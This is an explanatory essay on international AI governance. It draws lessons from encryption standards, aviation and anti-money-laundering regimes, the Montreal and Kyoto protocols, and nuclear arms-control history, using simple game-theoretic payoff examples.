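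That same year, documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden indicated that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. Suspicion fell mainly on Dual EC, a method for generating random numbers that the United States and ISO had both standardised. The NSA had supplied certain constants in Dual EC, and two Microsoft researchers had pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose them could have kept a secret key for predicting the method's output.

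Experts from several American allies, including Germany, Japan and Israel, objected to Simon and Speck. Reuters reported in 2017 that some of them feared the NSA was promoting the methods because it knew how to break them. The agency offered to drop all but the strongest versions, but some delegates still thought that it had not properly explained its design choices. In 2018 the committee rejected both methods for its standard on lightweight encryption, although nobody had publicly broken either of them. (A different ISO committee did accept them for use in radio tags.)

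When there are decent alternatives, a little distrust is enough reason for delegates to reject a proposed cipher. Suppose a sound cipher is worth 2 to a country, a secretly weakened one is worth −5, and a trusted alternative is worth 1.5. If q is the probability of a hidden weakness, the proposed cipher is worth 2(1 − q) − 5q, or 2 − 7q. That is less than 1.5 when q exceeds 1/14, or about 7%.

American encryption standards can still win trust abroad. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which the United States adopted in 2001, is used worldwide. Two Belgians designed it, and it won an open competition in which cryptographers from many countries tried to break the entries. China would probably be more willing to adopt an AI safety test if its own scientists had helped design it and search it for flaws than if the United States had finished it without them. Even with such cooperation, some tests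 for dangerous abilities might have to stay secret, because publishing the questions would help developers train their models to pass, or give dangerous information to others.

### When following the standard costs money or speed

Countries gain from a common railway or telegraph standard as soon as they adopt it, but a country can often gain by ignoring a safety rule while others comply. Abbott and Snidal's *International "Standards" and International Governance* therefore separates standards that solve coordination problems from those that face a prisoner's dilemma.

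A small change to the payoffs can turn one kind of game into the other. Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to require a long safety test before a company releases a powerful AI model. If both require it, each gets 3 from the shared standard, partly because each accepts the other's results. If neither does, each gets 1, and if only one does, both get 0. This is an assurance game, in which each country is willing to require the test if the other will.

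Now suppose a country loses 1 in money and time by doing the test, but gains 3 if it skips the test while the other country complies, because its products come out first.

| | China tests | China skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **US tests** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **US skips the test** | 3, −1 | 1, 1 |

Each country now does better by skipping the test, whatever the other does. If c is the cost of the test and g is the gain from being the only one to skip it, then a country does better by abandoning the shared standard whenever g is greater than 3 − c. In the example, g is 3 and 3 − c is 2.

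Other countries can change this by punishing any country that skips the test. If the penalty is p, a country that skips while its partner complies gets g − p, so it does better to comply if p is greater than g + c − 3. In this example, any penalty over 1 is enough. But the penalty has to grow with the advantage from cheating, and it has to fall on the country that cheats.

Countries follow international aviation standards partly because their airlines may otherwise be unable to fly abroad. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that governments founded under a 1944 treaty, sets minimum standards for aircraft, crews and air traffic control. A country that meets them can expect others to accept its safety certificates. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, note that the United States and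 others influence safety worldwide by barring airlines that fall short.

ICAO has audited national aviation regulators since 1999. In early 2015 its auditors found serious weaknesses in how Thailand licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and in December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which prevented Thai airlines from starting new American routes. Thailand set up a new regulator and checked its airlines again. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025.

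This threat is credible because the other countries would lose little by carrying it out and would protect their own passengers. Private companies add to the pressure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assuring Intelligence* points out that foreign airlines adopted American safety standards partly because insurers and business partners demanded them.

Commercial rivalry has still undermined aviation safety at times. Boeing concealed limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. American regulators had approved the design, and foreign regulators had largely relied on their judgement. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. Countries usually accept one another's certificates,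 but they can stop doing so within hours of a crash.

An aircraft has to land somewhere, so every country on its route has a chance to refuse it. Governments can similarly refuse to let a foreign company sell AI services on their territory. They have much less control over a model that its developer has published for anyone to download.

### What AI standards cover so far

ISO and the IEC have had a joint committee on AI since 2017. The American standards body runs its secretariat, and the committee first met in Beijing in 2018. Its work covers common vocabulary, risk management and how organisations should assess the effects of their systems. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and keep records. A company can hire an auditor to certify that it complies. But the standard sets no limit on what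 an AI model may be able to do, so a company could comply and still build a very dangerous system.

The European Union wants standards to carry more legal weight. Its AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. European standards bodies write the details. Once the EU formally accepts a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the matching requirements. The European Commission asked for these standards in 2023, but the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline. The first draft went out for public comment in October 2025. A month later, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready.

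Standards for particular industries can move faster because regulators already know the companies. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which advises governments on risks to the financial system, published a draft of twelve recommended practices for banks and insurers that use AI. According to Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the practices will probably influence bank supervisors even though they are not binding.

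There is less agreement about frontier AI itself. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model becomes powerful enough to need extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. Competition can also weaken these thresholds, as in a prisoner's dilemma. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) points out that OpenAI's safety framework lets the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

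### Borrowing from the Financial Action Task Force

In 2023 and early 2024, many people proposed a single international body for AI, with ICAO as one of the models. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that the search for one institution had already faded because the problems and the parties involved were too varied. Recent proposals are modeled on institutions in finance instead, especially the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing.

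FATF began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration by the G7, a group of rich democracies, and it has never had a treaty. Its members evaluate one another's laws and regulators. Countries with serious failings go on a grey list, and the worst go on a black list. FATF tells its members to take extra care with transactions involving blacklisted countries.

Most of the pressure comes from banks. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can face enormous fines and lose the relationships it needs to handle dollars. Many banks therefore avoid blacklisted countries altogether, and business with grey-listed ones becomes more expensive. Countries can get off the lists by improving their rules. The US Treasury's *Financial Action Task Force's June 2026 Working Group and Plenary* (2026) reports that FATF removed Namibia and Algeria from the grey list at its June 2026 meeting and added Iraq and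 Bosnia and Herzegovina. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to FATF's standards, according to RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026).

Shlomit Wagman, who once chaired FATF's risk group, proposed a similar system for AI in May 2026. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) argues that nuclear arms control is the wrong model because nuclear weapons were state programmes with identifiable facilities and tests that others could verify. Private companies build advanced AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. Like AI companies, banks are private, compete across borders and can endanger people far beyond their own customers.

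Under Wagman's plan, governments would first agree on broad norms about the risks that worry nearly everyone. Independent panels, with members from the public and private sectors, would then judge companies and countries by results. Those that complied would gain trust and market access, while the others would face rising costs. Wagman considers an understanding between the United States and China essential, but wants a wider group such as the G20 to enforce it.

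Trager (2026), who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, set out a more detailed plan in *Foreign Affairs* in December. He sees little hope at present for a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, but argues that a summit declaration could, within months, create a body to certify countries whose AI regulation met its standards. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) had already suggested certifying jurisdictions rather than individual companies in *International Governance of Civilian AI*.

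Trager's standards could require countries to ban the release of models that pose serious biological risks. They could also require outside safety evaluations, and strict supervision of any AI system that develops its successors with little human involvement. The body could read American law to learn whether the United States requires companies to report accidents, without needing inspectors in California. To learn what companies were doing, it could use data from the firms that supply their computing power.

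The penalty would be a loss of trade. Members could refuse AI products from badly regulated countries and stop selling them advanced chips, computing services or the machines that make chips. A few countries control much of this supply. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* explains that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and that it depends on mirrors from a single German firm. Trager thinks Washington and Beijing would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. In terms of the earlier example, he is trying to make p large enough to outweigh g.

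FATF's record suggests that pressure that works on Namibia may not work on the two countries that matter most for AI. Iran was still on the black list in June 2026, so a government can refuse to change if it is willing to accept the consequences. FATF has also been much gentler with powerful countries. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist Russia, despite Ukraine's repeated calls to do so. In its 2016 evaluation, FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, but it never put the country on the grey list.

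The American case also shows a problem with checking laws instead of conduct. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to disclose their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against American companies. A standards body that read only the statute would have kept giving the United States good marks.

The main objection comes from a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues, including Trager himself. They argue that national standards work fairly well for governing how people use AI. If France protects its citizens' privacy and the United States does not, France loses little. National standards are much weaker when states are racing to develop a technology, because a state that restrains itself may fall behind. They compare relying on national standards in such a race to hoping that unilateral disarmament will bring world peace. They also observe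 that the European Union, which has been the most eager to set such rules, is well behind the two leaders and so has less of a lead to lose.

Trager's later plan partly addresses this objection, since its trade penalties are meant to stop countries from gaining by weak rules. The penalties would work best on companies that want to sell abroad. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that national standards are hard to enforce against secretive defence establishments, and that governments sometimes exempt national security work from them. A military AI project has no export sales to lose, though cutting off its chip supply could still hurt it unless its government had stockpiled enough chips or could make its own.

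## What separates the treaties that worked from those that did not?

Trade penalties like those Trager proposes for AI have helped a treaty succeed before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, bans its members from trading certain chemicals with countries outside it, and every country has now joined. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, had no such ban and did little or nothing to reduce global emissions. Under both treaties, countries had a reason to leave the cuts to others, because the gases do the same harm wherever they are released.

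### How the Montreal Protocol changed incentives

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were drifting into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal that rich countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They soon agreed to phase CFCs out completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

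Ozone depletion was an unusually easy problem in some ways. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that complying with the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion, and that the country would gain more than $1 trillion, mostly from fewer cancer deaths, even if it acted alone. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. Barrett (2008) points out in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that these companies were also best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. DuPont announced its support for international limits in 1986.

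China and India wanted cheap refrigerators for their growing populations and at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol. The treaty gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 its members set up a fund, financed by rich countries, to pay the costs of switching from ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By July 2007 rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion.

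The trade ban gave countries a reason to join even if they cared little about ozone. Suppose 11 identical countries must each decide whether to give up CFCs. Doing so costs a country 10 and benefits each of the 11 by 2, so the country bears a net cost of 8. Without a trade ban, every country does better by staying out, although each would gain 22 − 10 = 12 if all joined.

Now suppose that members refuse to trade in CFC products with non-members, and that this trade is worth 2 to a country for each partner. If z of the other ten countries have joined, a country that joins too keeps its trade with those z members and loses its trade with the 10 − z outsiders. If it stays out, the reverse happens. So joining is better when

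2z − 2(10 − z) > 8,

which means when z is greater than 7. (This simplifies a model in Barrett's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2016).)

| Other countries that have joined | Gain from joining, no trade ban | Gain from joining, with trade ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | −28 |
| 5 | −8 | −8 |
| 7 | −8 | 0 |
| 10 | −8 | 12 |

The trade ban turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with a tipping point. Once eight countries have joined, the rest want to follow, but with fewer than five members, the ban makes joining even less attractive. The Montreal negotiators reduced this danger by having the treaty take effect only after at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption, had ratified it. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) cites research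 by Ulrich Wagner showing that, because of the ban, early ratifications caused other countries to ratify.

According to Barrett, members never had to impose the ban. Other countries believed the threat because members would have gained by carrying it out. Without a ban, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty and undone some of the members' cuts. Economists call this problem *leakage*.

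Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99% of their production and use of roughly 100 ozone-depleting chemicals. Their scientific advisers expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. CFCs also trap heat, and a study that Barrett cites found that by 2007 the treaty had cut greenhouse gas emissions four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol was supposed to. *An International Climate Success Story* (Rooper, 2024) reports that HCFCs, the gases that first replaced CFCs, are now becoming rarer in the atmosphere too.

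### How scientists traced the illegal CFC-11

Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production, and by 2010 they reported making almost no CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam. But in May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues announced that atmospheric CFC-11 was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They concluded that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, probably because someone in eastern Asia was making the chemical again.

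The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted to using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 another team of scientists compared readings from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan with wind records. Air that had crossed eastern China carried unusually high levels of CFC-11, and the team traced roughly half of the global increase to that region, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

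The Chinese government disputed the scale of the problem, but it inspected foam makers, closed illegal production sites and prosecuted offenders. Global emissions fell from about 69,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, close to their level before the cheating began.

Other members did not have to punish China, because the companies were breaking Chinese law and the government had little reason to protect them. The case is therefore better evidence about catching cheats than about stopping a government that has itself decided to cheat. Even catching them took about six years, a delay that the ozone layer could withstand but that a rival in an AI race might not accept.

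### What Kyoto lacked

Governments used Montreal's targets and timetables as a model for the climate treaties, according to Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019). But they left out the trade ban and set no limits for developing countries. Under Kyoto, rich countries were to cut their emissions by about 5% on average, and only from 2008 to 2012, but Barrett notes that the coal plants countries were building at the time would last 40 or 50 years.

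The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Its Senate had voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that left developing countries without limits. China and India joined because the treaty required no cuts from them. Russia promised only to stay at its 1990 level, and by 2005 its emissions were almost 29% below that level because its economy had collapsed. It could sell the difference to other countries as permits to emit.

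Canada had promised to cut its emissions by 6%, but by 2005 they were 25% above the base year. The penalty for exceeding a limit by 100 tonnes was to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own next limit, so it could demand a generous one or leave. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011 and faced no penalty.

Other members could also suspend a cheating country from trading permits. But if that country was a large seller, suspending it would raise the price of permits, so countries that needed to buy them would be reluctant to impose the penalty.

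All 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol throughout met their targets, although nine of them had to buy credits from abroad. Barrett (2022) cites an estimate that Kyoto reduced emissions by 7% in the countries that had limits, but had at best no effect on the world's emissions because production moved elsewhere. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets countries choose their own targets and has no penalty for missing them. The United States has left it twice, most recently in January 2026 (*How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*).

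It is hard to say how much of the difference between Montreal and Kyoto came from treaty design. Nearly every industry used fossil fuels, and in 1997 there were few cheap substitutes. A ban on trade in goods made with fossil fuels would have covered almost everything and could easily have started a trade war.

The best evidence that design mattered comes from industrial gases that both treaties affected. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making an HCFC coolant. Under Kyoto, rich countries could earn credits by paying factories in developing countries to destroy it. Barrett cites a calculation that destroying all of it would have cost less than €100 million, and that paying for this directly would have saved €4.6 billion. Some factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the coolant, which gave them a reason to make more of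 the coolant and its by-product. In 2007, Montreal's members agreed to phase out HCFCs faster. By one estimate, that decision would help the climate about as much as Kyoto had been designed to.

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, as was the case with CFCs. But DuPont, which made CFCs, had substitutes to sell. A chipmaker has no substitute if governments restrict its best product, so it would have less reason than DuPont to support a treaty.

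### Why coordination is easier than enforcement

Barrett claims more generally in the 2016 paper that states coordinate fairly easily when each wants to do what the others are doing, but struggle to cooperate voluntarily and seldom manage to enforce cooperation on each other. In slides from the same year, *The Paris Agreement*, Barrett called the international system "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination".

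A treaty without enforcement tends to stay small, as a simple example shows. Suppose there are 20 countries, and cutting pollution costs a country 1 unit but gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 0.3 units. If all 20 cut, each gains 20 × 0.3 − 1 = 5 units, but a country that cuts alone loses 0.7.

Now suppose that members of a treaty cut only when it benefits them as a group. Three members would each get 0.9 for a cost of 1, so they would not cut. Four would each get 1.2, a net gain of 0.2. None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would then stop cutting. But a fifth country gets 1.2 by staying out and only 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 by joining. The treaty therefore stops at four members, however many countries there are.

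People in laboratory experiments are often more generous than this model predicts, because many of them will contribute as long as others do. But the model helps explain why Barrett would rather change countries' incentives than appeal to their goodwill. One successful treaty limits oil pollution from ships. Coastal countries had a reason to bar tankers that did not meet its technical standard from their ports, and as more ports enforced the standard, shipowners had more reason to meet it.

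Using trade penalties to enforce cooperation has its own risks. Barrett and Dannenberg asked groups of players to vote on whether to link trade to a public good, so that members would impose tariffs on anyone who did not contribute. Groups tried this less often when it required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point than when a single vote was enough, but they were more likely to end up cooperating and earned more overall. In theory, cooperation is also harder if countries can retaliate with tariffs of their own, as China and the United States surely could in a dispute over AI.

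### What happens when the location of the danger is uncertain

Fear of a catastrophe can sometimes replace enforcement. If everyone knows that a little more pollution will bring disaster, no country gains by polluting more. Barrett and Dannenberg found in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) that players usually cooperate when they know the threshold for catastrophe, even if they are unsure how bad crossing it would be, but that cooperation collapses when they don't know where the threshold is.

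Their next experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, measured how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to undermine collective action. Each player in a group of ten could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each player €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players could make non-binding proposals and pledges.

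Some groups knew that the threshold was 150. To reach it, each player had to buy all ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, for €6 in total. Other groups knew only that the threshold lay in a range around 150, with every value equally likely.

The width of the range determines whether an expensive chip is worth buying. If the range is w chips wide and the group's total already lies within it, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by about 1/w. The chip is worth about €0.05 + €15/w to the player who buys it, which exceeds its €1 price only when w is less than about 16.

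| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the last chip needed | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

With the widest range, a chip that costs €1 is worth €0.20 to each of the ten players, or €2 to the group. The group gains from each purchase, but the buyer ends up €0.80 worse off, so the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma. The 40% figure is partly due to bad luck in where the threshold fell. Averaged over the threshold's possible positions, the groups facing the narrowest range had a 75% chance of avoiding the loss.

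In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether a warning partway through a game could help a group succeed if it had started out very uncertain about the threshold it had to reach. They divided 240 people at the University of Western Australia into groups of six. Each player received $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 to a common account in each of ten rounds. If a group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone in it lost 90% of what they had left.

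Ten groups knew the threshold was $120. The other 30 knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, ten of these 30 got a vague warning that it was between $84 and $156, ten got a more precise warning that it was between $108 and $132, and ten got no warning. Taking account of where the threshold might fall, the average chance of avoiding disaster was 90% with a known threshold and 42% with no warning. The vague warning did not help (38%). With the precise warning, the chance was 61%. That warning clearly increased contributions in the later rounds, but with only ten groups per condition, the higher chance of success could be due to luck.

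Even with the precise warning, most groups aimed for the middle of the range. About $2 more from each player would have guaranteed safety, but only two of the ten groups contributed enough. The players were students playing for $40, not governments, and none could gain power over the others by holding back. Still, governments know much less about where AI might become uncontrollable than these players knew about their threshold.

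### What the average treaty achieves

People who cite the Montreal Protocol or smallpox eradication as precedents are choosing from a small set of famous successes. Few of them mention the 1988 Toronto conference, which called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. By 2004, emissions had risen by 32%. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each adopted the cut as a national target, and all four missed it.

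Steven Hoffman and colleagues looked at a much broader sample in a 2022 meta-analysis. Hoffman wrote in an article for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. They pooled the results of the 82 that reported enough detail. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security.

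Of the design features negotiators can choose, only enforcement showed signs of making the other treaties more effective. Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* gives financial sanctions and expulsion as examples of enforcement, and reports that complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier added in a Nautilus interview, *Do International Treaties Work?*, that treaties negotiated among a few countries seemed to do better than those with hundreds of members. That is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement that begins with the United States and China.

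Trade treaties worked whether or not they had formal enforcement, probably because a country can easily punish a trading partner on its own. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled them illegal. The European Union threatened tariffs on products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that President George W. Bush needed to win in the next election. Bush dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The European tariffs would have hit only the offender, whereas a country that went back to polluting to punish a treaty violator would harm other countries too.

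These averages don't show that most treaties are useless. The Montreal Protocol is an environmental treaty, and it worked. Countries also tend to write treaties about problems that are getting worse, which can make a treaty look harmful. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, but it is hard to see how the treaty could have caused the increase. The finding about enforcement has a similar weakness, since governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. Still, if all we know about a proposed AI treaty is that it is a security treaty without penalties, we should not expect much from it.

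### Does it take a disaster?

Some advocates of AI regulation expect governments to act only after a serious accident. Disasters have sped up some agreements. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Within five months governments had adopted two conventions, one requiring countries to warn others of a nuclear accident and the other on emergency help.

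The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, compares Chernobyl with other shocks and suggests five conditions under which a disaster leads to an international agreement. The harm must cross borders and have a clear cause. A trusted institution and a workable solution must already exist, and governments must have political reasons to cooperate.

Chernobyl met all five conditions. The fallout could be traced to a Soviet reactor, and the Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, whose experts had written voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance over the previous two years. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 harmed no other country and produced no treaty. But it led American power companies to set up a body to inspect one another's plants. That body became the model for an international one after Chernobyl.

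COVID-19 spread worldwide, and the WHO already existed, but governments disagreed about whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory. In December 2021 the WHO's members decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement, and in May 2025 they adopted it without the United States. They left the hardest question, how countries would share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them, for a later annex. Countries could not sign the agreement until they had settled the annex, and the agreement would then need 60 ratifications to take effect. The WHO cannot punish a country that breaks the agreement. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that most existing tools for monitoring countries' pandemic preparations are voluntary or rely on self-reporting.

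Gas warfare led to a treaty more slowly than Chernobyl did. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, although an 1899 international declaration had banned shells designed to spread it. Governments signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925, seven years after the war ended. It prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons, but countries could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to use them in retaliation. The United States did not ratify it until 1975. Italy had ratified it by 1928 but used mustard gas in Ethiopia less than ten years later.

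The ozone layer does not fit the five conditions as neatly as the newsletter suggests. Scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, which made the danger vivid, but they confirmed that CFCs were the cause only after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. A disaster is also not always necessary, since governments agreed in 1959 to keep Antarctica free of military bases without a disaster to prompt them. With so few cases, the conditions are a list of things that help, and the newsletter itself presents them as only a rough guide.

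Agreements reached soon after a disaster tend to require little of governments. The Chernobyl conventions did not close any reactors or limit how countries could build new ones, and the duty to report accidents did not cover nuclear weapons. If an AI system caused a disaster that crossed borders, governments might agree within months to warn each other about the next one. They would find it much harder to agree on limits for the systems, especially if each government still thought it could gain by having the most powerful one.

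## Have great powers ever given up a weapon that mattered?

Rival governments have agreed to limit many kinds of weapon, from battleships to nerve gas. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that this record is a good guide to limiting AI. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and it is hard to think of another technology that could take the place of frontier AI.

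### What counts as a substitute

How much a government loses by giving up a weapon depends on whether it has a substitute, meaning another weapon that can do the same military job about as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nuclear weapons alone are worth 100 to a country, chemical weapons alone are worth 40, and both together are worth 105. A country with both loses 5 by giving up its chemical weapons, while a country with only chemical weapons loses 40. If a worldwide ban is worth 10 to each country because it no longer has to fear its neighbours' chemical weapons, the nuclear power will sign and the other will refuse.

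Smaller countries have often given up weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to powerful allies, whose protection can take the place of a weapon. A major power has no stronger country to protect it, so their claim covers only major powers.

Great powers also distinguish between developing a weapon and deploying it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but countries can still develop them and send missiles through space to their targets. Both superpowers had largely abandoned the idea of basing weapons in space by the time they signed, so the treaty required them to give up little.

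*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives a broader account of why arms control succeeds. Governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which includes its cruelty to soldiers, its harm to civilians and its effect on political stability. They must also be able to agree on clear limits. On this account, a government might give up even a very useful weapon if it found the weapon horrible enough.

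### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and nothing could substitute for them. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the next few months a rare moment when influential people in a country with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

The idea came from scientists. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt of a nuclear arms race in 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb. In early 1946 the State Department asked a group of experts led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, to work out a plan. They rejected a ban enforced only by inspectors. Civilian and military nuclear work were so similar, and national rivalries so strong, that they thought inspectors alone could never give countries enough security.

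They proposed that an international authority own or run every dangerous operation, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb fuel. Any country that opened such a plant would break the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would spread its own plants among many countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would be warned and would still have plants of their own.

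Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, added stricter terms. Violators would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then discuss how to check compliance. The Soviet Union would also keep its veto.

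Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Suppose no agreement is worth 1 to each country and a completed agreement is worth 2. A country that carries out its part gets −3 if the other then backs out. If the other side keeps its word with probability p, going first is worth 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3. That is better than no agreement only when p is above 80%.

Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to halt its own bomb project and open its territory to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs while the Soviet Union might be building some in secret. By the summer of 1946, neither government's trust in the other was close to 80%.

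Diplomats often solve this problem by dividing an agreement into small steps, so that being cheated at any one step does less harm. If being cheated left a country with 0 in the example instead of −3, it would need to be only 50% confident that its rival would comply. Baruch's plan did have stages, but the United States would give up its bombs only near the end. Even a few bombs were a huge advantage over a rival with none, so it was hard to find a small first step.

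Soviet officials had other reasons to refuse. They expected the United States and its friends to outvote them in the new authority, and without a veto they could not have blocked punishment. Inspectors would have seen Soviet military sites and could have reported them to Washington. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so he could expect the American monopoly to end even without an agreement.

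At the end of 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report based on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, and their mistrust had been growing since early 1945. Support for the plan in Washington was partly cynical, and the administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control by mid-1946. Historians know much less about how seriously Stalin considered the plan, because Soviet records are scarcer.

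### The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The superpowers had more success in stopping other countries from getting the bomb. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, they formed a tacit partnership to do so, and serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was a bargain between the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons and everyone else. The five promised not to share the technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but without a deadline. In return for help with civilian nuclear power, the others promised not to acquire weapons and to accept IAEA inspections.

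The superpowers could agree to this because it protected their lead over other countries. The Soviet Union especially wanted to stop West Germany from getting the bomb, and the United States did not want an ally to be able to drag it into a nuclear war. Cheating was also less dangerous than it would have been in 1946. As Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first.

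The other countries gave up more. West Germany and Japan were rich and technically advanced and could probably have built a bomb, but they had American protection. When South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the 1970s, the United States used that protection to pressure it, and South Korea backed down. Sweden is harder to explain this way, since it was neutral and had done serious work on a bomb before giving it up in the 1960s. But it may have counted on American help in a war with the Soviet Union.

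None of the five original nuclear powers has given up its weapons. Nine countries now have them, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which left it. Donald Trump said in November 2026 that "once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard to not have them."

### Limits on the superpowers' own arsenals

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to limit their nuclear weapons. In 1986 they had more than 60,000 between them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute now counts about 4,400 usable Russian warheads and 3,700 American ones, according to *Три в уме*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. That is a cut of almost 90%, the largest in the history of arms control.

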